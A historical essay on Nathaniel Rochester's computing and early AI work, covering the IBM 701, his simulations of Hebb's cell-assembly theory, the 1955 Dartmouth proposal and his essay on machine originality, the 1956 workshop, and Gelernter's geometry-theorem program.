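# Nathaniel Rochester, the Dartmouth proposal and early optimism about artificial intelligence

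## From radar to simulated nerve cells: Rochester's work up to 1956

Nathaniel Rochester (1919–2001) was an American computer engineer and the chief architect of the IBM 701, the first scientific computer that IBM built in series. In August 1955 he joined John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon in asking the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer study of "artificial intelligence". Their request, known as the Dartmouth proposal, gave the field its name, and historians usually date the field from the resulting workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. The proposers expected a small group to make significant progress in a single summer, and writers on forecasting have since treated that expectation as a standard example of overconfidence about AI. Before the proposal, Rochester had designed large computers and had tried to simulate a small network of nerve cells on one of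 them, with mixed results.

### Radar and the 701

Rochester took a degree in electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1941 and went straight into radar work. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Nathaniel Rochester* (1995), he worked at MIT's Radiation Laboratory until 1943 and then at Sylvania Electric Products until 1948. At Sylvania his group built the arithmetic unit, the circuits that add and multiply, for Whirlwind, an early computer at MIT. He joined IBM in November 1948 as an associate engineer. He designed the architecture of an experimental machine called the "test assembly" and then led the architecture of two larger machines. One was a tape processing machine, the prototype of the IBM 702 for business customers. The other was the 701, which IBM called the Defense Calculator during development.

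Rochester shared responsibility for the 701 with Jerrier Haddad, who ran the engineering. Rochester decided which arithmetic and logical operations the machine should have and how a program would use them. The IEEE Computer Society, in its award notice *Nathaniel Rochester*, credits him with writing programs and testing them on paper, which saved much time.

The 701 was a stored-program computer, or in the language of the time an automatic calculator. It kept its instructions in the same memory as the numbers it worked on, so a new task needed only a new list of instructions and no rewiring. One kind of instruction, especially important for Rochester's later work, compared two numbers in memory and, depending on which was larger, made the machine either continue down the list or jump to another place in it. A program's next step could therefore depend on results it had just computed, which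 was enough to decide whether a simulated nerve cell fired.

Memory was the main constraint. The 701 held 2,048 words of 36 bits each, or about nine kilobytes. It stored the bits as spots of electric charge on the faces of 72 cathode-ray tubes, called Williams tubes, with 1,024 bits on each. In an interview in the National Museum of American History's *Nathaniel Rochester Oral History Excerpt* (1973), Rochester recalled that IBM had seriously evaluated RCA's rival Selectron tube and found the Williams tube much simpler. IBM could not buy tubes good enough for a practical memory, so its own physicists made them.

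Biographers claim two "firsts" for this period, and both claims are overstated. Some call the 701 the first mass-produced scientific computer, but IBM built a series of only 19, which is hardly mass production. Remington Rand had been delivering its UNIVAC since 1951, and IBM's smaller 650 later sold in far greater numbers.

The other claim concerns the assembler, a program that lets people write short names for operations and memory cells and translates them into numbers. Without one, a programmer writes every instruction as a number, made up of a code for the operation and the address of the memory cell it acts on. Adding an instruction in the middle shifts the addresses after it, so the programmer has to correct every reference to them. The historian Cordeschi (2007), in *AI Turns Fifty*, says that Rochester wrote the first assembly program for the 701. This wording is safer than that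 of IBM's 1981 biography of Rochester, reprinted by Modha (2006) in *Nathaniel Rochester III (1919-2001)*, which credits him with "the first symbolic assembly program". That credit needs qualification, because David Wheeler's loading program for the EDSAC computer in Cambridge was already translating letter codes into binary instructions in 1949. Rochester published on the technique in 1953, under the title "Symbolic Programming".

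In 1954 IBM made Rochester engineering manager of the 700 series. The series included the 704, which succeeded the 701 and had circuits for floating-point arithmetic, in which numbers are stored as digits plus a scale factor. When IBM Research began in 1955, he moved there to direct work on computer theory and experimental machines. By then he was using the 701 to test a theory of the brain.

### Hebb's theory

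Donald Hebb, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, published the theory in *The Organization of Behavior* in 1949. A nerve cell, or neuron, sends out a brief pulse when the combined effect of pulses from other cells is strong enough. Pulses pass between cells at junctions called synapses, some of which have a stronger effect than others. Hebb proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth or chemical change makes the first cell better at firing the second. This was an assumption, which Milner (1957) kept in *The Cell Assembly* while conceding that neurophysiologists had still not found the processes behind learning.

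Hebb tried to derive a theory of concepts and thought from this rule about pairs of cells. If a particular sight repeatedly fires the same scattered cells, the connections among them strengthen. Many of those connections run in loops, so activity can keep circulating after the sight has gone. Hebb estimated that it lasts about half a second, roughly as long as attention stays on one thing. He called such a group of cells a cell assembly. Once an assembly exists, firing enough of its members sets off the rest, so part of an object can call up the whole, and the group can stand for a concept. Hebb explained a train of thought as a chain of assemblies, each setting off the next.

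The idea is attractive because it joins two kinds of memory. Kaplan, Sonntag and Chown explain in *Tracing Recurrent Activity in Cognitive Elements (TRACE)* that circulating activity holds a memory for a short time and also strengthens the connections, which then make the activity easier to start and sustain.

In a made-up example, cell C fires when its total input reaches 1.0. Cell A supplies 0.6 and cell B supplies 0.5, so C fires only when A and B fire together. Each time this happens, both strengths rise by 10 percent. After five joint firings, A supplies 0.97. After six, it supplies 1.06 and can fire C without B, so the net has learned to complete a pattern from one of its parts.

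The same rule causes trouble if it continues to apply. After twenty joint firings, A supplies about 4.0, four times what C needs, and nothing in the rule brings the figure down again. Another cell, D, might start with a weak connection to C of 0.2. If D happens to fire along with A and B, its connection also grows, because it too has taken part in firing C. After seventeen such coincidences, the connection exceeds 1.0 and D can fire C alone. In a net where strengths only ever rise, these accidents accumulate until almost any cell can set off almost any other, leaving no separate assemblies to represent separate things.

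A programmer can stop the strengths from growing without limit by putting a ceiling on them, but this does little to control the spread of activity. Milner, who had been Hebb's student at McGill, explained why by comparing Hebb's net with a nuclear reactor. In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others, and the output stays steady when each fission leads on average to exactly one more. Activity in Hebb's net holds steady when each firing cell fires on average one other. In a reactor, a rise in activity slightly lowers that average, which corrects the disturbance. In the net, a rise in activity increases the average, because pulses arriving together add up and push more cells over their thresholds. A small rise therefore grows until every cell is firing as fast as it can, and a small drop continues until no cell is firing. Milner concluded that such a net has only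 two stable conditions, "full on" and "full off", neither of which is a cell assembly.

Hebb's cell assembly lacked inhibition, meaning connections that make the receiving cell less likely to fire. Milner's explanation was that many physiologists had opposed the idea in the 1940s and Hebb went along with them. That cannot fully explain the omission. Brown (2020), in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, finds it strange because Hebb had stressed inhibition in his master's thesis and in an unpublished essay.

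### The simulations on the 701 and 704

Rochester had run into the problem by experiment before Milner's argument appeared in print in 1957. He worked with Lois Haibt, W. L. Duda and John Holland, who later developed genetic algorithms, and the four published their results in 1956 as "Tests on a Cell Assembly Theory of the Action of the Brain".

Hebb had written his theory in words, so the first job was to turn it into rules a machine could follow. Milner lists four things that determine whether a cell fires in Hebb's theory: how many pulses reach it within a few thousandths of a second, how strong the synapses carrying them are, whether the cell is still in the brief period after its last pulse when it cannot fire, and how fatigued it is. A simulation along these lines advances in small time steps. At each step, the program adds up the input to every cell, compares the total with the cell's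 threshold, fires the cells that pass and are able to fire, and then strengthens the connections that helped. Such model cells are now called "integrate-and-fire" neurons, and *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026) classes Rochester's among them.

The first runs, on the 701, failed. Cordeschi, working from the transcript of a talk Rochester gave in March 1955, reports that cells that fired together did not form assemblies on their own. Hebb's rule was not enough to produce the assemblies Hebb had wanted. Rochester's group then turned to a modification that he attributed in the talk to "one of Hebb's students". The student was Milner, so the group was using his revision about two years before he published it.

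In the 1957 version, Milner gives the cortex two kinds of cell. Cells with long fibres excite cells elsewhere, and when they fire they also switch on cells with short fibres, which inhibit the cells nearby. If one cell can fire ten others, and those ten a hundred, the spreading activity soon brings in so many inhibitory cells that most pulses fail to fire the cells they reach. When only one pulse in ten still succeeds, each firing cell fires one other on average and the activity levels off. Inhibition then rises and falls with the number of cells firing, which returns the activity to that level whenever it drifts, a self-correction that the reactor has and Hebb's net lacked.

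To keep the activity inside one group of cells, Milner also assumed that a firing cell inhibits its neighbours more than itself, so that the cells already active shield one another and keep re-exciting the same group. Fatigue eventually weakens the group, its inhibition of other cells fades, and another group takes over, sometimes abruptly. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture first given at IBM, the statistician Good (1959) cited the 1956 paper and summarised the revision as mostly excitatory synapses within an assembly and mostly inhibitory ones between assemblies.

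The size of the simulated nets is a little uncertain. Cordeschi gives 63 neurons, each connected to about eight others, for the net under test in March 1955 after Milner's change. *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* gives 69 for the net that failed to form assemblies in the 1956 paper. These may be two different nets, or one of the figures may be a mistake. Either way, the nets were tiny, and the 701's limited memory largely explains why. Sixty-three cells with eight connections each have about 500 connection strengths. At one word each, these would fill a quarter of the machine's memory, not counting the program or the record of which cells had just fired.

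The runs on the larger 704 went better. Rochester and the other three reported that cell assemblies had formed from an initially unorganised net. They also reported a plausible mechanism for short-term memory, and they saw assemblies grow and "fractionate" (lose some of their cells or break up), as Hebb's theory called for. But they wrote that the assemblies "do not yet act just as the theory requires", and they expected further changes to both the theory and the simulation.

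That moderate claim seems about right for the evidence. The early runs are the firmer result, since they showed that assumptions many people found persuasive did not produce the promised effect when a machine worked through them. The later runs showed that some version of the theory could produce assemblies, but how much this reveals about brains depends on how freely the group chose the thresholds, the rates of fatigue and the strength of inhibition. Milner acknowledged a similar weakness in his theoretical model, where excitation and inhibition balance only within certain ranges of values, and he could only postulate that the real values lay inside them. A program needs actual numbers for these values. It can show that a workable combination exists, but physiologists would still have to find out whether the brain uses it.

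Later researchers on cell assemblies have seen the tests as a pioneering attempt that came too early. Kaplan and colleagues count the paper among the first examples of modern connectionism, the study of thinking through networks of simple units. They regret that hardly anyone followed it up, because attention went to networks that sort patterns into classes. *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* mentions only the failure to obtain assemblies with sustained activity and credits the success to more realistic models, the earliest from 1986. That account fits the first runs but somewhat understates the 704 results, in which the four did report assemblies, though imperfect ones. Later work supported Milner's view of inhibition. *Generation mechanism of cell assembly to store information about hand recognition* (2019) treats inhibition during learning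 as essential for assemblies to form and stay separate.

### What a simulated brain could prove

Rochester gave his talk at the Institute of Radio Engineers' convention in New York, in a symposium on how to build machines that behave like the human brain. The other speakers were the Harvard computer scientist Anthony Oettinger, the biologist Otto Schmitt of the University of Minnesota, and Warren McCulloch of MIT, who had published a mathematical model of nerve cells with Walter Pitts in 1943. According to History of Information's *The Design of Machines to Simulate the Behavior of the Human Brain* (2014), invited questioners then cross-examined the speakers. Pitts and Marvin Minsky were among the questioners.

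McCulloch opened by arguing that the brain proves a machine can do what brains do, but he warned that it would be "a long time" before engineers matched the brain, a computer that weighs three pounds and runs on twenty-five watts. He put the brain's memory at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ bits. Even the lower figure is more than a hundred million times what the 701 could hold.

Oettinger distinguished two reasons for simulating a brain. An engineer may want a useful machine, which need not copy nature, just as people learned to fly by means quite unlike a bird's. A scientist may want to understand the brain and use the computer to test hypotheses about it. Rochester's experiments had the second purpose. He cautioned that if the simulated net behaved as Hebb predicted, this would support the theory, but "it could not prove that the theory correctly represents living nets". If the net behaved differently,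 the theory might have to change. By the time Rochester spoke, the first runs had already led his group to change it.

He also explained where in the theory the computer was useful. His Theorem A, roughly Hebb's rule, was a claim about single neurons. It was supposed to imply Theorem B, about the formation of assemblies and concepts, which in turn was supposed to imply Theorem C, about behaviour. Psychologists could check Theorem C against what they already knew. Hebb had argued from each level to the next in prose. Rochester wanted to use the computer to test the step from A to B, which had failed in the first runs. The levels are loosely defined, as Cordeschi remarks, but the method was sound and it lasted. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who soon wrote programs that imitated human reasoning without simulating neurons, likewise preferred programs to verbal theories because writing a program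 exposes gaps in the theory.

Under Rochester's scheme, a net of sixty-odd cells may fail to form assemblies because of a fault in the theory, the simplified neuron, or merely the size of the net, and the failure alone is not enough to determine which. Milner's argument, which does not depend on the runs, explains why Hebb's net should be unstable at any size, so the group had good grounds for blaming the theory.

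Schmitt's objection was more fundamental. He thought the success of large digital machines was drawing attention away from more brain-like ones. People decide quickly on sketchy and conflicting information, using what he called "grey logic", whereas computers work in black and white. Cordeschi reads this complaint as covering simulated neuron nets too, since their units either fire or do not. Schmitt also thought that people often solve hard problems by getting near a solution, then trying things more or less blindly and checking the results. Oettinger was more hopeful, and thought programmers could in principle build the whole background of explicit knowledge into a computer "in one swoop".

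Five months after the symposium, Rochester and Minsky signed the Dartmouth proposal. In his contribution, Rochester asked how a machine might use randomness to solve a problem when every method it has been given fails, a question similar to Schmitt's. He hoped that neuron nets would provide part of the answer.

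## The Dartmouth proposal and Rochester's plan for an original machine, 1955 to 1956

### McCarthy's idea and the Rockefeller Foundation

John McCarthy, who had the idea for the summer study, came to Dartmouth College in February 1955 as an assistant professor of mathematics. He had been interested in thinking machines since 1949 but had never programmed a computer, and Dartmouth did not own one. Penn (2023) writes in *Animo nullius* that MIT was opening a computing centre, funded by IBM, to 25 other New England colleges, and that McCarthy met Rochester through his role as Dartmouth's representative. Rochester invited him to spend the summer of 1955 at IBM in Poughkeepsie, New York. McCarthy (1987) recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* that the job converted him to working on AI full time and with computers.

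McCarthy had heard of a successful summer study that the RAND Corporation had run on a defence topic, and he thought several people working full time on intelligent machines might also make significant progress. He also wanted a bold name for the project. He and Claude Shannon were editing a book of papers on automata, and Shannon had ruled out any title that hinted at machine intelligence. Many of the papers they received struck McCarthy as pedestrian. For the summer study, he decided to "nail the flag to the mast" and call the subject artificial intelligence.

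McCarthy approached the Rockefeller Foundation in February 1955, according to Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, which is based largely on participants' notes. Warren Weaver, the foundation's director of natural sciences, referred him to Robert Morison, who directed biological and medical research. Weaver had written a book on information theory with Shannon, but Penn found that he privately told Morison he was "very doubtful" that the foundation should do anything. Morison met McCarthy and Shannon in June. He considered mathematical theories of the brain "pre-Newtonian" and wanted psychologists in the group, if only to keep the others from "speculating too wildly on how the brain might work".

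Morison also asked for a wider range of participants. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), McCarthy and Shannon responded by bringing in Minsky and Rochester as fellow proposers. Nilsson (2010), an AI researcher and historian of the field, writes instead that during the summer at IBM, McCarthy and Rochester persuaded Shannon and Minsky to join. That cannot be quite right about Shannon, who was already at the June meeting, where Rochester was mentioned only as a possible participant.

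Shannon was famous, and the National Research Council doubts that the foundation would have paid McCarthy much attention without him. Rochester brought IBM's standing and a practical knowledge of large computers. McCarthy was only beginning to acquire that knowledge, and Minsky had not needed it for his doctoral thesis on nerve nets. The proposers also expected the two older men's employers, Bell Laboratories and IBM, to pay their own staff, which made the project cheaper.

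The four asked for $13,500 for two months. Six salaries of $1,200 made up more than half of it, and the rest was for two graduate students, rail fares, rent, a secretary and contingencies. The items as printed add up to only $13,000, so at least one figure is wrong. In a letter of 30 November, which the Rockefeller Archive Center quotes, Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks, about the same amount per week. He called it "a modest gamble for exploring a new approach".

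### What the four proposed

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) asked for "a 2 month, 10 man study". The group would work on the assumption that every aspect of learning, and every other feature of intelligence, can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The proposal gave no argument for this conjecture.

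The group would try to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The four proposers thought that well-chosen scientists working together for a summer could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems, but they did not say how to judge whether an advance was significant.

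The proposal then listed seven topics. On computers, it argued that the main obstacle was "not lack of machine capacity, but our inability to write programs" that made full use of existing machines. On language, it speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules of reasoning and conjecture. On neuron nets, it reported partial results, including those of Rochester and John Holland, and called for more theory. It also called for a theory of the size of a calculation. A machine that can check an answer can in principle try every possible one, but this is usually far too slow, and nobody had a general way to measure how much better another method was.

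The remaining topics were self-improvement, abstraction, and randomness and creativity. The four thought that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, and that some existing schemes for this deserved study. They did not discuss the risks of such a machine or how to control it. On creativity, they conjectured that creative thinking differs from competent but unimaginative thinking by including some randomness, which intuition must guide. They called the idea "fairly attractive and yet clearly incomplete". Rochester probably contributed it, since it closely resembles his own essay.

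The definition of the AI problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human seems to come from a mailing list that McCarthy sent round after the workshop. Nilsson and others quote it as part of the proposal, and some copies of the proposal include the list at the end.

Each of the four proposers added a statement of what he would work on. Shannon wanted to apply information theory to computers and brain models, and McCarthy wanted to design an artificial language in which a machine could make conjectures and refer to itself. Minsky planned a machine that would build a model of its surroundings and try out actions in the model before taking them. He hoped to have a design "fairly close to the stage of programming" by the summer. Hertog, in a recent article for Dartmouth's alumni magazine, mistakenly attributes that sentence to McCarthy. Rochester's statement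 is less well known than the joint text, partly because the reprint in *AI Magazine* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 2006) omits all four individual statements.

### Rochester's essay on originality

Rochester called his statement "Originality in Machine Performance" and wrote that he had worked on the problem sporadically for about five years. He began by complaining about how automatic calculators were programmed. The programmer normally supplies a rule for every situation that may arise, and the machine follows the rules slavishly. If the rules contradict each other slightly, the machine gets confused and the programmer can blame only himself. Sometimes he must also have the machine solve a problem very laboriously when "just a little intuition" would lead straight to the answer.

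To explain what was missing, Rochester used a model of thought by the British psychologist Kenneth Craik, who had died in 1945. Craik suggested that thinking consists of building small engines in the brain that simulate the world and so predict it. To take an example that is not Rochester's, suppose someone wants to get a piano through a narrow door. From what he sees, he abstracts a few widths and heights. Together with his habits and drives, these give him a goal and a possible action, such as standing the piano on end, and start the engine that fits the situation. The engine predicts the result of the action, and if the prediction matches the goal, he acts.

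This works when the person's culture has already given them a suitable method. Rochester compared such a person to a stored-program calculator whose program covers the case. More elaborate rules can still fit this description, such as rules that call for testing several actions in turn or, in tic-tac-toe, considering the opponent's possible replies.

Rochester then turned to problems that nobody in the culture can solve, such as an open question in science. The scientist tries every reasonable action and each one fails. In the model's terms, his engine simulates the world incorrectly, and he has to keep modifying it until it works. Because the rules he has learned are slightly wrong, he must do something his teachers would consider unreasonable. Originality, in Rochester's sense, means solving a problem on which every method the solver already has fails. Rochester thought a child faces the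 same task whenever a problem lies outside its experience, even if adults know the answer.

Purely random choices would produce unreasonable actions, and there are usually far too many possibilities, of which only a tiny fraction are any good. Rochester therefore wanted guided randomness, in which some judgement limits random departures from known methods to promising ones. The human equivalent is a hunch. He thought that fairly new problems need only a little randomness, while long-unsolved ones may need "a really bizarre deviation from traditional methods".

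The nearest practical technique Rochester knew was an extension of the Monte Carlo method, which estimates an answer by repeated random trials when a direct calculation is too hard. To estimate the chance of winning a game of patience, for instance, a machine can shuffle and play 2,500 games and count the wins. The proportion won will usually be within two percentage points of the true figure. Rochester proposed using such results as a guide to what one can ignore. Someone studying a process with twenty possible causes might vary them all at random, find that only three matter much, and then solve the equations for those three. This is useful but falls well short of an original machine, because a mathematician would presumably still choose the twenty causes and simplify the problem.

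### Why chance, and how to control it

Rochester himself raised the obvious objection to using chance, which is that one could try the possibilities in order, starting with the one most likely to succeed given present knowledge. He gave three reasons for using chance instead, some better than others.

One of Rochester's arguments for randomness was about scientists as a group. A hard problem may take more than one lifetime, so many people have to work on it, and choosing approaches at random keeps them from all duplicating one another's work. A hundred scientists who each pick one of a hundred approaches at random will cover about 63 of them, whereas scientists who all follow the same ranking will all start with the same approach. Rochester thought that dividing the work systematically would take "impossibly detailed communication". That is plausible for an open problem, where nobody has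 a list of approaches to share out, but it is not a reason for a single machine to behave randomly.

He also appealed to game theory. Someone who competes with others often does best with a mixed strategy, choosing at random among several moves with fixed probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit any pattern, so the safest policy is to choose each move at random with equal probability. Rochester applied this to people growing up in competition with one another, but the answer to an unsolved physics problem does not change in response to the physicist's choices.

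He argued that machines would probably need randomness to overcome "the shortsightedness and prejudices of the programmer". This seems to me the best of the three arguments, though it is limited.

Randomness can compensate for a programmer's poor ranking of the options, but it cannot produce an option the program cannot express. Rochester conceded that the need for randomness "has clearly not been proven".

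Rochester thought it would not work to have the calculator generate a random number once every 10,000 steps and execute it as an instruction. He expected this to produce chaos until the machine reached a forbidden operation or happened to execute a stop instruction.

Errors seemed to Rochester to do less harm in a brain than in a calculator. An error in a calculator's memory is as likely to hit the most significant digit as the least. In a 35-digit binary number, an error in the last digit changes the value by 1, while an error in the first changes it by about 17 billion. By contrast, people who are half asleep, slightly drunk or feverish tend to say things that almost make sense. Rochester wondered whether the brain is built so that a small error in reasoning adds randomness "in just the right way", perhaps controlled by whatever mechanism puts our actions in order.

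The British physicist Donald MacKay had proposed a similar idea in a 1949 report. Mendon-Plasek recounts in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* that MacKay imagined a machine whose responses depended on a mixture of signal and random noise. With too little noise, the machine would be predictable and lack imagination. Some extra noise at the right moments would give it "bright ideas" that it could follow up logically, but too much would lead to "insanity". Warren McCulloch circulated the report in the United States, but Rochester did not cite it and may not have known about it.

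Rochester saw two reasonable routes to an original machine. Researchers could find out how the brain manages originality and copy it, or take a class of real problems that require originality and try to write a program that solves them. He thought either would probably succeed eventually, but he did not know which would be quicker or "how many years or generations it would take". He had mostly followed the brain route, because he already knew the state of computers and programming and wanted to master the rest of the relevant science.

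Rochester had run his neuron-net simulations partly to find a suitable way of introducing randomness, but he admitted that so far they "have not yielded a way to solve problems requiring originality". Too many links between neuron activity and problem solving were unknown. He planned to finish the simulations by the summer and then try to write a program for a limited class of problems, but he declined to predict how far he would get.

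### What the argument leaves out

A hypothetical calculation helps separate the strong part of Rochester's argument from the weak part. Suppose a known method has 10 steps, with 10 options for each. That makes 10 billion possible methods. Only 90 of them differ from the known method in one step (10 steps with 9 alternatives each), and 3,645 differ in exactly two (45 pairs of steps with 81 combinations each). A machine that tests one method per second would need about 317 years to try them all, but only a minute and a half to try the one-step changes and about an hour to try the two-step changes.

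If the known method is nearly right, a solver should start with small departures from it. But the counting gives no reason to choose them at random, since a machine could work through the 90 in order. Small departures also do not help with the old, stubborn problems for which Rochester recommended something bizarre. Almost 3.5 billion of the methods differ from the known one in all ten steps, and a solver who has to search those gains little from knowing it. The example also assumes that each test takes one second, but checking a single idea about an unsolved scientific problem may take months.

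A machine needs some way to pick out the promising departures. Rochester called this a hunch, and the four called it intuition in their joint text, but neither word is specific enough to program from. If a machine already had good intuition, most of Rochester's opening complaint would not apply to it. He described where a machine needed guidance but left open how it could get it.

Learning from failed attempts is one possible source. Cordeschi describes a program that Anthony Oettinger wrote in 1952, which simulated a child sent out shopping. It went from shop to shop at random until it found the article it wanted, and it remembered where it had seen that article and other goods so it could later go straight to them. Random exploration was useful because the program kept what it found. But Oettinger had decided in advance what there was to learn, which no one has done for a problem that calls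 for originality in Rochester's sense.

### The workshop, summer 1956

In May 1956 McCarthy sent Morison a list of eleven participants. Six were to stay for the whole period. Rochester, Shannon and Oliver Selfridge were to stay for four weeks, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon for the first two. The group would concentrate on programming a calculator to form concepts and generalisations, though McCarthy warned that this might change.

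Attendance changed as well. Grace Solomonoff says the workshop ran for roughly eight weeks, from about 18 June to 17 August, while Nilsson gives six weeks. Only McCarthy, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and possibly Minsky stayed throughout. Minsky's name is missing from an attendance record for the whole week of 16 to 20 July. MacKay and Holland never came. Ray Solomonoff listed twenty people who came at some point, but a typical session had between three and about eight. They met in the mathematics department, where one afternoon they looked up the word "heuristic" in a large dictionary. In AI it came to mean a rule of thumb that shortens a search but can fail.

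Rochester was busy with the IBM 704 and sent one of his students, Trenchard More, to the workshop in his place for three weeks. Rochester also attended some of it himself and was there in August.

McCarthy later gave two explanations for the short stays. In *The Dartmouth Conference* he blamed the timing of the grant, which came only in December, when most people already had firm summer plans. He doubted that the group had spent all of it. In a 2011 interview he said that the foundation had given far too little. Both may be true, since a small grant could have discouraged people from committing to a whole summer and then gone partly unspent because they stayed only briefly.

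The gap in Rochester's essay came up in the discussions, though the participants may not have had the essay in mind. On 23 July the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described his homeostat, an electromechanical device with four connected units. Whenever it became unstable, it kept changing its connections until it settled down. More and Ray Solomonoff noted two faults in it. It did not remember earlier solutions, and the time it needed rose exponentially with the number of units, as one would expect of an unguided search. Ashby was fascinated that a table of random numbers contains everything one could want, so that "selection is the only problem". McCarthy similarly thought that the real problem was how to speed up the search.

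Newell, Simon and their colleague Clifford Shaw had the most concrete answer. Their program, the Logic Theorist, looked for proofs in symbolic logic and, as Cordeschi explains, used the results of each choice to guide the next step. It applied a heuristic method to a well-defined task and did not need the bizarre departures that interested Rochester. According to McCarthy, only they and Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose program learned to play checkers, came with results from working programs.

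On 7 August, with ten days left, McCarthy was still asking the others about a common project. He favoured chess, possibly on the IBM 704. Minsky strongly opposed it and preferred his own idea of a program to prove geometry theorems. Samuel thought checkers would do as well, and Shannon liked chess but doubted its relevance. Rochester wanted to solve problems from William Feller's textbook on probability, though he would accept chess "if there is nothing better". His choice fits the plan in his essay to take a limited class of problems and write a program for it. A textbook problem has a definite answer, but the solver must first work out how to set it up. Ray Solomonoff thought Feller's problems were too hard to begin with. The group never agreed on a project, and McCarthy recalled "no real joint work".

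The Dartmouth project also produced no joint report. McCarthy had hoped to present the summer's work at a symposium on information theory in September but missed a deadline. The symposium's proceedings included the Logic Theorist paper and the paper on cell assemblies by Rochester's group, so Rochester had finished the simulations about when he said he would.

Ray Solomonoff wrote in his notes that the project "wasn't very suggestive". He had got his own report reproduced, met some interesting people and learned "how poor most thought in this field is". He conceded that the others might eventually invent a thinking machine just by working on more and more interesting special problems. Trenchard More, who had come only because Rochester was busy, was much warmer about the project. He described each member's interests in detail and named eleven people who had influenced him, including Rochester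 and Solomonoff.

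## IBM's work on artificial intelligence and its retreat, 1956 to the 1960s

After the workshop, IBM brought McCarthy into its research laboratory. According to the National Research Council, the company then seemed likely to pursue AI vigorously. Rochester's main contribution in these years was to bring one of Minsky's ideas back to IBM and pass it to a colleague, who turned it into one of the best-known early AI programs.

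### Minsky's sketch and Gelernter's program

On 13 August 1956, near the end of the workshop, Minsky described a machine that would prove theorems of school geometry. It would draw diagrams to suggest subgoals, intermediate statements from which the theorem would follow. Minsky later told the writer Pamela McCorduck that he had sketched the search procedure and simulated it by hand in about an hour.

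Minsky's hand simulation produced a very short proof that a triangle ABC with equal sides AB and AC also has equal angles at B and C. The usual schoolbook proof adds a line down the middle of the triangle, but Minsky's procedure compared the triangle with its own mirror image. AB matches AC, AC matches AB, and the angle at A matches itself, so the triangle is congruent to its reflection and the angle at B equals the angle at C. The Greek mathematician Pappus had used the same argument in the fourth century. Minsky rediscovered it on paper, although some writers credit a computer.

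Grace Solomonoff writes that Rochester probably attended the session of 13 August and certainly talked a lot with Minsky about the idea. Rochester became very enthusiastic and described it to Herbert Gelernter, a physicist at IBM who had not been at Dartmouth. Gelernter already had some interest in the subject, and Modha notes that he was one of six IBM employees on the proposal's list of people who might want to attend.

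*Intelligent Behavior in Problem-Solving Machines* (Gelernter and Rochester, 1959), first printed in IBM's journal in October 1958, set out the plan. They wanted a machine that would prove theorems without an advanced decision algorithm, a procedure guaranteed to settle every question in the subject. It would rely on simple mathematics and ingenuity, much as a clever high-school student does. Geometry was a test case for the larger question of how a machine can use heuristics to work through a problem.

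Gelernter's program worked backward. It took the statement to be proved, listed other statements that would each prove it, and did the same for each of those until it reached premises or earlier theorems. But the list grows at every stage, and most of its entries are false. A person can see from the figure which ones are false and ignore them. Gelernter gave the program a figure too, in the form of coordinates for the points, and had it check each proposed statement by calculation.

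One of the program's early proofs shows how this works. Point D lies on the line that bisects an angle with its corner at B. Perpendiculars from D meet the two sides at A and C. The theorem is that DA equals DC. In an example with measurements I chose, BD is 5 units long, BA and BC are 4, and DA and DC are 3.

Two segments are equal if they are matching sides of congruent triangles, so the program looks for triangles that contain DA and DC. Triangles ABD and CBD do, but there are two ways to match them so that DA pairs with DC. One also pairs BD with BC, whose lengths in the figure are 5 and 4, so the program discards it. The other pairs BD with itself and BA with BC, which agrees with the figure. The program then has to prove that the triangles are congruent. They share the side BD, their angles at B are equal because BD bisects angle ABC, and their angles at A and C are both right angles.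 Two angles and a matching side are enough to prove congruence, so DA equals DC.

The program used the figure to rule out false statements, never as evidence for a theorem. If a statement is false in a figure that satisfies all the premises, it cannot follow from them, so the program could safely drop it. A statement that is true in the figure may be true only by accident, so the program still had to prove it. Even a true statement might not make the proof easier. In the example, proving that angles DAC and DCA are equal would establish the theorem, but it is no easier than the original problem.

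The program had about 20,000 instructions and ran on an IBM 704, where it proved its first theorem in early spring 1959. In 1960 Gelernter and his colleagues reported that it had since solved many problems from high-school textbooks and final examinations, some of them hard for an average student. They estimated that it would have produced about 1,000 subgoals at each stage without the figure, but accepted only about five with it. Over three stages, this reduced the number of possible paths from about a billion to about 125.

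Gelernter's program used the figure to pick out the promising steps from a mass of bad ones, which was the role Rochester had given to hunches in his essay. But Gelernter needed no randomness, and the method depends on having something like a figure to check steps against. Logic and most of algebra have no obvious equivalent. The program was also not original in Rochester's sense, because the textbook methods it used were enough for the theorems it proved.

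Gelernter was nevertheless optimistic. He wrote in 1959 that three years earlier most people had not expected the geometry machine to exist by then, and that hardly any expert would now dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within another three years. His prediction was wrong, though his confidence is understandable because sceptics had just been wrong about his program. But success in geometry, which had such a convenient filter, was weak evidence about subjects without one.

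### Lists, LISP and games

Nobody could predict how many subgoals a theorem would generate, so the program had to use memory flexibly. Newell, Shaw and Simon had already done this with lists. Each item on a list is stored with the address of the next, so a program can put a new item in any free cell and link it in by changing one address. In *A Fortran-Compiled List-Processing Language*, Gelernter, Hansen and Gerberich describe how they added list functions to FORTRAN, IBM's language for scientific programs, to make the geometry machine easier to write.

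McCarthy had advised the geometry project, and in the summer of 1958 he worked at IBM again at Rochester's invitation. He tried to write a program to differentiate algebraic expressions. Differentiating a sum requires differentiating each part, and a part may itself contain a sum, so the natural program calls itself. FORTRAN did not allow this, so that autumn at MIT McCarthy began developing LISP, a list-processing language that did. AI researchers used it for decades.

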